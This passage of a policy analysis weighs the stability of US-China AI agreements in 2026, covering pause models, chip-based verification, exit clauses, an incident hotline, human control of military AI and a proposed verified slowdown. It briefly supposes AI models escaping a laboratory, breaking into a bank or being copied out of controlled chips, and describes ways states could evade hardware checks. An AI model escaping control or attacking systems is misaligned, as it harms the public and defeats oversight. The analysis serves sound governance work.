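| 0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 7% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 22% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 36% |
| 24 | 5.7 | −1.3 | 56% |

The pause lasts longer when a successful cheat has less to gain. With the baseline figures, cheating is worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds one in six, which happens after about nine months. Gan assumes a smaller reward, with payoffs of 2.5 for complying, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for getting caught. Cheating is then worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 68%, and the pause lasts for more than two years.

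Inspections that find violations quickly may cost more than governments will pay. In Gan's example, neither side will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating, which pays for only enough monitoring to find a violation after 18 months on average. If the response to a violation is immediate, the agreement holds for 18.9 months. It holds for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, and never starts if monitoring costs twice as much. A two-month delay in responding shortens the agreement from 18.9 months to 10.9, and so does computing power that doubles every three months. Limits on new chips would therefore help a pause last longer. So would a commitment by both sides to the same safety research, which extends the agreement from 18.9 months to 25.5. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than the agreement lasts in any of these cases.

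Near-equal rivals have less time. If they are level, a secret programme puts the cheat ahead at once, so how long an agreement can last depends on how large a lead is decisive. In Gan's example, no agreement can start if six months of progress is enough, and an agreement lasts about a year if it takes 12 months of progress. A very small gap therefore causes problems in both Gan's model and Stafford and Trager's, although for different reasons.

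Gan also finds a case in which greater danger weakens an agreement. The threat to restart development deters cheating. But if a race looks deadly enough, the honest side would rather stay paused and fall behind than restart, so its threat isn't believable. In a scenario where unrestrained development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, Gan finds that the threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

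### When rules have to be built into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss chips that could do some of the inspecting, in *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would prove what the chip had computed, or stop it from doing certain things. States could use these processors only to check compliance and punish violations by other means, or they could use them to block forbidden work, such as training above a set limit without safety tests. The chips would accept new rules only if all or most of the member states had signed them cryptographically.

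Aarne and Petrie use a simple condition to compare the two. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1, winning a race U, and losing it nothing. If z is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and v is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins the race, the agreement holds when

U × (1 − z) × v < 1

If U is 1.5 and z is 10%, v has to be below 0.74. If U is 2, the baseline value, v has to be below 0.56, which leaves little room for a head start.

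Checking alone keeps v close to one half because, when one side breaks the rules, the other can still use its chips freely and respond at once. Built-in rules could make v larger. A state that secretly unlocked all its chips would be racing against a rival whose chips were still restricted, and it could refuse to sign the update that would release them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think checking alone would probably be more stable, if it deals with the risks that led to the agreement.

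Built-in rules become necessary if even a short violation could bring dominance or cause a catastrophe before anyone could respond. If the chips report almost immediately, a violation would have to do this within perhaps hours, which Aarne and Petrie didn't find plausible in 2025. The faster AI can improve itself, the stronger the case for built-in rules.

If an agreement that relies only on checking collapses, both sides can switch all their chips to forbidden work the same day, which could start a faster race than the one they had stopped. When the rules are built into the chips, a state that wants to leave has to manufacture new chips without the restrictions, and the others can watch it do so. A hidden flaw in the chips would remove this protection.

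Both kinds depend on knowing where the chips are. A state might claim to have lost some in a shipping accident and then use them in a secret data centre, but they would stop working if they needed a regularly renewed licence. Large-scale tampering during manufacture is easier to catch than small-scale tampering. If inspectors thoroughly examine one in every 1,000 finished chips, they have a 63% chance of examining at least one altered chip when 1,000 have been altered, and a 99% chance when 5,000 have. A cheat who needs only a few chips, for example to copy a model out of the system, would probably get past them.

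### How a limit ends

States may refuse a limit because they can't see how they would get out of it. Finke surveyed treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once its purpose was met. Their exit provisions mostly cover what happens when one member wants to leave early.

For a limit on the computing power used in training, Finke recommends a fixed first period, followed by conditions for raising the limit in steps. A new organisation, set up at the start, would write those conditions. They should reflect the real level of risk, leave states enough control over their own affairs, be easy to verify and have precedents, in that order of importance. These aims conflict. A calendar date is easy to verify, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe, and companies could spend the whole period preparing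 to sprint when it ends. A council of safety experts could judge the risk better, but governments might not accept its verdict.

Finke's plan postpones the hardest question, and the new organisation may never agree on an answer. Postponing it could still be better than writing conditions now for systems that nobody has built. Gan's figures suggest keeping the first period short, because even if both sides want the pause in the first month, it may no longer deter cheating by the twentieth.

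Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. Such a clause can strengthen an agreement. In the seven-month timeline, open notice saves the other states the three months spent on discovery and the month spent on confirmation, so they can start to respond on the first day. A state that can leave openly also has less reason to cheat.

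### Building the checks before the limits

In July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AI company employees used an open letter called Pacing the Frontier to ask Washington for the capacity to pace automated research. The 1,324 signatories included Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, according to Willison (2026). They feared that automated research could make AI advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The letter says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), which found the wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories asked for help developing those tools, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

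IFP examined the case for the letter and found good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but much less evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It still recommends preparing now, because better verification would let governments limit only a few dangerous activities. Without it, they might have to choose between intrusive inspections and shutting down whole data centres.

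The technology is immature. IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on it. They are developing meters that use a data centre's power consumption to infer what kind of work it is doing, methods for re-running small samples of a computation to see whether the results match, and AI inspectors that would read secret files, answer one agreed question and then have everything else erased from their memory.

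IFP wants a consortium of government and industry to build test clusters and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. An ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. IFP also proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. Meanwhile, US intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres abroad. The precedent is Project Vela, which developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests. American researchers began that work in 1959, four years before the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

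Preparation meets the design rule because Washington can begin without trusting Beijing. But Chinese inspectors would suspect hidden back doors in equipment designed only by Americans. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing it jointly, or putting two security processors in each device, one from each side, that must agree. IFP wants Washington to prepare verification measures with China through the two countries' AI dialogue, but also wants stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation to extend the American lead. A longer lead would give the United States more time to catch cheating during a pause, but it could also make Washington less interested in a deal, if Stafford and Trager are right.

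### Whether small deals leave the race untouched

States may keep small agreements faithfully because they don't have to give up anything important. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of long-range missile launchers each had. Both kept the deal for years but put more warheads on each missile, so their arsenals continued to grow. A limit on large training runs could similarly shift spending to better algorithms, or to many smaller runs that together achieve the same result.

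A small deal could also do harm if leaders mistook it for a solution. Suppose a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and misread accidents add a 2% risk of war. If governments notified each other of incidents and this halved the risk of war, the combined risk would fall from 16.7% to 15.9%. A larger agreement might cut the risk from the race to 5%. If satisfaction with the notification deal made that larger agreement about nine percentage points less likely, the deal would do as much harm as good. That is a fairly large effect for a notification system, but a president who has just announced an AI deal with China may well feel less pressure to seek another.

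The same 1972 agreements support the opposite case. They also created a commission where the two sides could raise suspected violations, and each side promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. Later negotiators built on these arrangements, and the 1991 START treaty cut deployed warheads to about 6,000 on each side. But that treaty came nineteen years after the 1972 agreements, which is a long time to wait if powerful AI is close.

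Tested equipment and trained inspectors carry over to a larger agreement much better than a record of keeping small promises. If work on a small agreement cut the average time to discover a secret programme from three months to one, then two years into the pause in the timeline, the cheat's chance of finishing first would fall from 56% to 18%. A hotline would not change that figure, though it might still prevent a war.

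## Applying the test to the US-China arrangements of 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China reached a public agreement that set up a hotline for AI incidents. In November, an American official announced a second agreement, on AI in military decisions. That autumn, Amodei proposed slowing AI development, eventually with China's participation, but neither government has accepted the proposal. Each of these three arrangements requires more trust than the one before. For each, an assessor can ask what a party would gain by cheating, how soon the cheating would be detected, which shared risk the arrangement reduces, and whether it depends on a promise not to exploit a decisive advantage.

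### The incident channel and the dialogue

During Trump's visit to China in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials discussed AI in September during trade consultations held just before Xi's visit to Washington, Xinhua reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating an incident channel in those meetings.

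Each government then published its own list of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists, and they are nearly identical:

| | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the dialogue | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
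| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text keeps "AI". The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but it would matter in a later agreement to limit superintelligence, because the two governments would need to know whether they were limiting all advanced AI or only systems far beyond human ability.

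These texts require the two governments only to set up the channel and to meet. Neither text obliges a government to report anything, so a government that kept quiet about an accident would not violate either one. Bessent said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

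In a speech on November 10, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not commit to slowing development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On October 8 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman referred him to the department in charge, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026). EconoTimes reported that the exchange was still pending on November 17. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen two days later would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count that conversation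 as the exchange. But neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor reports of Bessent's remarks the next day mention a separate session on AI. Missing the date would be a small failure, though it was the only deadline in the agreement.

A government that cheated by hiding an accident would gain very little beyond avoiding some embarrassment and keeping foreign officials from learning what its models can do.

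**How soon would it show?** That depends on where the accident happens. If an American model broke into a Chinese bank, as in the earlier example, the bank would soon notice, although it might take longer to work out who was responsible. If a model tried to escape from a laboratory in California and failed, Beijing might learn of it only from the company or a leak by an employee. The channel is therefore most reliable for accidents the other side would have discovered anyway. Yet a failed escape may be the more useful warning, because it could show both countries a danger before anyone suffers from it.

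**Which shared risk does it reduce?** The channel mainly reduces the risk that a government will mistake an accident for an attack. How much it does so depends on details the governments haven't published. Private companies run the leading American models, so the US government can't warn China until a company has reported the problem. Suppose, as an illustration, that the company reports in time in 70% of cases, that officials then agree to send an alert in 80%, and that someone in Beijing who understands the alert answers it in 80%. Only 45% of warnings would arrive in time to help, even though each step usually works. Rules for companies and a staffed desk at each end would improve the channel more than warmer relations between the two presidents.

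The telephone line does not depend on a promise not to exploit dominance. If one state later became dominant, the other would lose a useful line, but it would have given up nothing else by agreeing to it.

At the same summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the attention to working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. An AI channel would also benefit from being less dependent on them, since an accident may happen when the presidents aren't on good terms.

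### Human involvement in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

This announcement doesn't seem to be based on any published text. In China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, and Trump calls for cooperation on super intelligence. The account doesn't mention military decisions. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China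 Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism.

The leaders may still have agreed on the point in private, since official summaries leave out much of what is said. Bessent may also have turned a general remark by Xi about human control into something more definite. He had a reason to emphasise it, because he had no specific results to report from the trade talks. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, an assessor should treat it as an American description of what the two men said.

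Bessent's wording also leaves the scope unclear. In the interview, he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that picks out and attacks a single truck on its own would violate the broadest version but comply with the narrowest.

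The word "involved" leaves almost as much room for interpretation. An officer who must approve 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each, and will probably accept most of what the software recommends. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that can allow a weapon to select its own targets after a person launches it. The US armed forces could therefore comply with a loose version of the agreement without changing anything.

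A useful comparison is the statement Joe Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024, which affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was also not a treaty and had no inspections, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so each could later hold the other to the same public words. It also concerned one rare decision that presidents have strong reasons to keep for themselves. The United States had already adopted the policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

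The new understanding, if Beijing confirms it, would cover many more decisions than the nuclear statement, including ones that officers make every hour in a war. That makes it more ambitious and much harder to keep. Neither arrangement limits the advice that AI may give, so a president could launch missiles because software had wrongly reported an attack and still have kept human control over the decision.

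Outsiders would struggle to check whether a weapon needs human approval to attack. A software setting can determine whether a drone waits for an operator's permission, and it could be changed after an inspector leaves. Investigators may not be able to tell from wreckage whether a person gave the order. Armed forces could keep tamper-resistant records of each approval, but they would be reluctant to show a rival records that reveal how they fight.

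A state gains little in peacetime from secretly giving its weapons autonomy because, as with nuclear launches, a programming error could drag it into a war. The gain can be large in wartime, when an enemy can disable any drone that needs an operator's approval by jamming its radio link. If a state gains 0.1 from cheating and loses 0.3 if caught, as in the previous section's example of a hidden accident, it should cheat only if it is at least 75% sure of getting away with it. If a war raises the gain to 1 and the penalty stays the same, the state needs to be only 23% sure. The penalty might also disappear in a war between the US and China, because they would have little cooperation left to lose.

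The understanding is therefore most reliable before a war, when it could also do the most good. Its main benefit to both countries is a lower risk that software starts or widens a fight by mistake, for example when American and Chinese drones meet near Taiwan. A telephone line between commanders would also help, because a state whose drone has fired in error needs to explain that quickly.

The understanding doesn't depend on a promise not to exploit a decisive advantage. A dominant state could conquer its rival while following the rule, as long as a human approved every attack, and the rule wouldn't make the conquest easier. A weaker state that followed the rule might lose some speed in battle, but it would keep its weapons and could drop the restriction if the other side cheated.

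### A verified slowdown

Amodei's proposal comes much closer to the question of who will build the most powerful AI. Amodei set out three steps in September, prompted partly by the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
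2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI may advance unchecked. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs the support of governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

The steps don't have to happen in this order. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a White House accord on superintelligence advocated similar steps for the industry.

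"Pacing" in this plan means that companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm their safety. In the November sequel, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He wants legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. He also restates the third step as coordination with China while the United States keeps its export controls.

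The plan accepts the adviser's argument that losing the race to an authoritarian state would be a disaster, but concludes that a careful leader has room to slow down. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up the American lead. Preserving that lead makes the plan easier to sell in Washington but gives Beijing a serious reason to object. If China is seven months behind and both countries work at half speed, China will need 14 months instead of seven to reach the present American level.

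#### What a cheat could gain

Suppose the two countries agree to develop AI at half the current pace, and the honest side takes seven months to discover a violation, confirm it and respond, as in the timeline in the previous section. A follower that starts seven months of progress behind and secretly continues at the full pace gains half a month of progress on the leader every month. After seven months, it is still three and a half months of progress behind. If the leader cheats instead, its lead grows to ten and a half months. Either result would be unwelcome to the honest side, but probably not decisive.

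Faster automated research changes this. If AI lets the cheat advance at four times the current pace, while the honest side continues at half, the cheat gains three and a half months of progress every month. A follower would draw level in two months, long before the other side was ready to respond. A cheating leader would be more than two and a half years of progress ahead after seven months. (These figures leave out what each side learns from the other.)

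A limit on AI that does AI research therefore matters more than a limit on the general pace of AI development. Amodei's proposed speed limits target the right activity, but they are principles for legislation, so they would bind only companies subject to that law. An international version would have to cover Chinese companies and both countries' government projects.

#### Who would do the checking

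Embedded evaluators could provide some of the evidence an international agreement would need. Someone with an employee's access can see much that a satellite can't, such as how much of the research AI is doing. But Amodei's example of an evaluator is METR, an American organisation, and Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on its word alone. If Chinese evaluators worked inside Anthropic, they could learn the methods that keep it ahead, and Chinese companies would worry about American evaluators for the same reason. The two governments might accept a mixed team that could answer only agreed questions, but they would still need a way to find undeclared projects.

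Pacing is also harder to inspect than a halt in one respect. During a halt, a large training run is evidence of cheating. When some training is allowed, inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden work in the same building and on the same chips. But companies have less reason to cheat if they can keep improving their products.

#### What happens when the slowdown ends

If researchers use the time well, a slowdown reduces the largest shared risk, which is that a government or company will lose control of its AI. It is less clear whether the slowdown depends on a promise not to exploit a decisive advantage. While it lasts, China can respond to cheating by speeding up its own development, so it doesn't have to trust the United States. But development continues, and the plan is meant to preserve the American lead. If powerful AI does bring a decisive advantage, the United States will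 probably reach it first, though somewhat later and more safely than without a slowdown, and China will then have only American restraint to rely on.

A permanent halt would avoid this because neither state would acquire the advantage, but Amodei rejects a halt. His third step could work as a temporary agreement while the two countries negotiate over what comes next. If they expected those talks to fail, Beijing would have reason to leave the agreement early, while it could still catch up. In its first year, the slowdown therefore doesn't depend on a promise not to exploit the advantage, but it may later.

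#### What the two governments say

Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly accepted such a plan. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes reported that in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while acknowledging that the technology has harmful elements that need careful management. Taken literally, his opposition rules out a worldwide body with power over American companies. It leaves room for a bilateral agreement, and Trump has spoken of joint guardrails with Xi, but the purpose of a verified slowdown would be to control AI development.

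Xi has been more favourable to common rules. In July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks. Xinhua (2026) reported in September that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role and says it is willing to continue the AI dialogue with Washington. None of these statements commits China to slow down. They are also easy for a country that is behind to make, since international rules might restrain the leader more than the follower.

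The second step of Amodei's plan may be a particular problem for Beijing. Asked on November 16 about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that countries shouldn't draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles (China News Service, 2026). A group of democracies that set the pace of AI among themselves and then invited China to join would probably draw the same criticism. Yet without some agreement among American companies, Washington would have little to offer China in return for restraint.

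### The results side by side

| | Incident channel and dialogue | Humans in military decisions | Verified slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December | Both governments announced it; its operation is unclear | Bessent announced it; no public text | A proposal that neither leader has accepted |
| What a cheat would gain | Less embarrassment, some secrecy | Little in peacetime, faster weapons in war | A longer lead or a chance to overtake, possibly dominance |
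| How soon it would show | Within days if the other country is the victim, perhaps never if the accident stays in a laboratory | Perhaps only in battle, and perhaps not even then | Months, unless inspectors have very good access |
| Shared risk it reduces | Mistaking an accident for an attack | Software starting or widening a war | Losing control of advanced AI |
| Does it depend on a promise not to exploit? | No | No | Not at first, but probably by the end if the leader keeps its lead |
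| Most useful next step | Agree on what to report, who answers, and when companies must tell their governments | Publish a common text that defines "involved" and "major" | Jointly test ways of checking automated research |

The middle column shows that poor detection alone doesn't make an agreement fail. Cheating on human involvement would be almost impossible to catch, but a state would have little reason to do it in peacetime. The slowdown would have far better inspections than either of the other arrangements but would still be the least secure, because cheating successfully even once could be worth so much more.

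### Rivalry in the same week

These agreements didn't interrupt the competition. AsiaOne reported that on the Monday of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the best American AI chip China could buy was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only with a licence.

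He saw no contradiction. He thought American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but that this had nothing to do with whether a human should approve a major military operation. He is largely right about the military understanding, because countries don't need equal numbers of chips to keep a person in charge of an attack or to run an incident channel. Xi received Trump three days after the new chip restrictions and called for more coordination on AI, which counts against the view that rivals can't cooperate on anything while they compete.

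The chip restrictions bear much more directly on a slowdown and could help to enforce one, since a Chinese project with fewer chips would need longer to overtake. But Bessent also said that China had ordered few H200s while trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If Chinese companies switch to domestic chips, Washington will learn less from export licences about how much computing power China has, and inspectors will have to find out in some other way. The restrictions also give Beijing a reason to ask what it would get for accepting a limit. It could demand access to better chips, the concession Amodei wants to withhold.

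Trade disputes could also undermine the arrangements. ABC News reported that in September the two leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months, and they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes analysts' concern that the chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal will test a fragile détente. The incident channel would be most useful if the truce collapsed, but a government angry about tariffs might refuse to answer it.

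### How much the agreements prove

In the September texts, the two leading states agreed to a channel and a dialogue while competing openly, at a time when Trump had been saying that beating China mattered most in AI. This refutes the versions of the adviser's argument that say great powers racing towards superintelligence can't reach any agreement on AI.

They don't refute the careful version, in which only promises that leave one side at the other's mercy fail. On that view, small agreements like these should be possible, so their existence is almost no evidence against it. Suppose that an assessor starts with a 20% chance that a full bargain is within reach. If it is, a hotline has a 90% chance of appearing in 2026, and if it isn't, the chance is still 80%, because a hotline asks so little. News of the hotline should then raise the estimate from 20% to only 22%. (These are illustrative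 figures.)

It is also too early to tell whether the two states will keep the agreements. Neither government has publicly reported using the channel, and the military understanding hasn't been tested in a battle where involving a human would slow down a weapon. Neither agreement settles who may build the most powerful AI or what its owner may do with it.

But the lack of a full bargain in 2026 is weak evidence that one is impossible. The two governments don't appear to have tried to negotiate one. Trump opposes global rules that would constrain AI, and Xi hasn't said what limits he would accept on China's own development. A government that sees little danger, or expects to win, may decline a deal it could have trusted, so the lack of one may reflect what the leaders want more than what they could enforce.

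An agreement that requires its parties to give something up would be better evidence. For example, one government might report a dangerous laboratory failure that the other could never have discovered. Or the two might let joint teams test unreleased models. That would go well beyond the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects, because each side would learn what the other can do. If such a step had a 40% chance when a full bargain is possible and a 10% chance when it isn't, seeing it would raise the same assessor's estimate that a bargain is possible from 20% to 50%.
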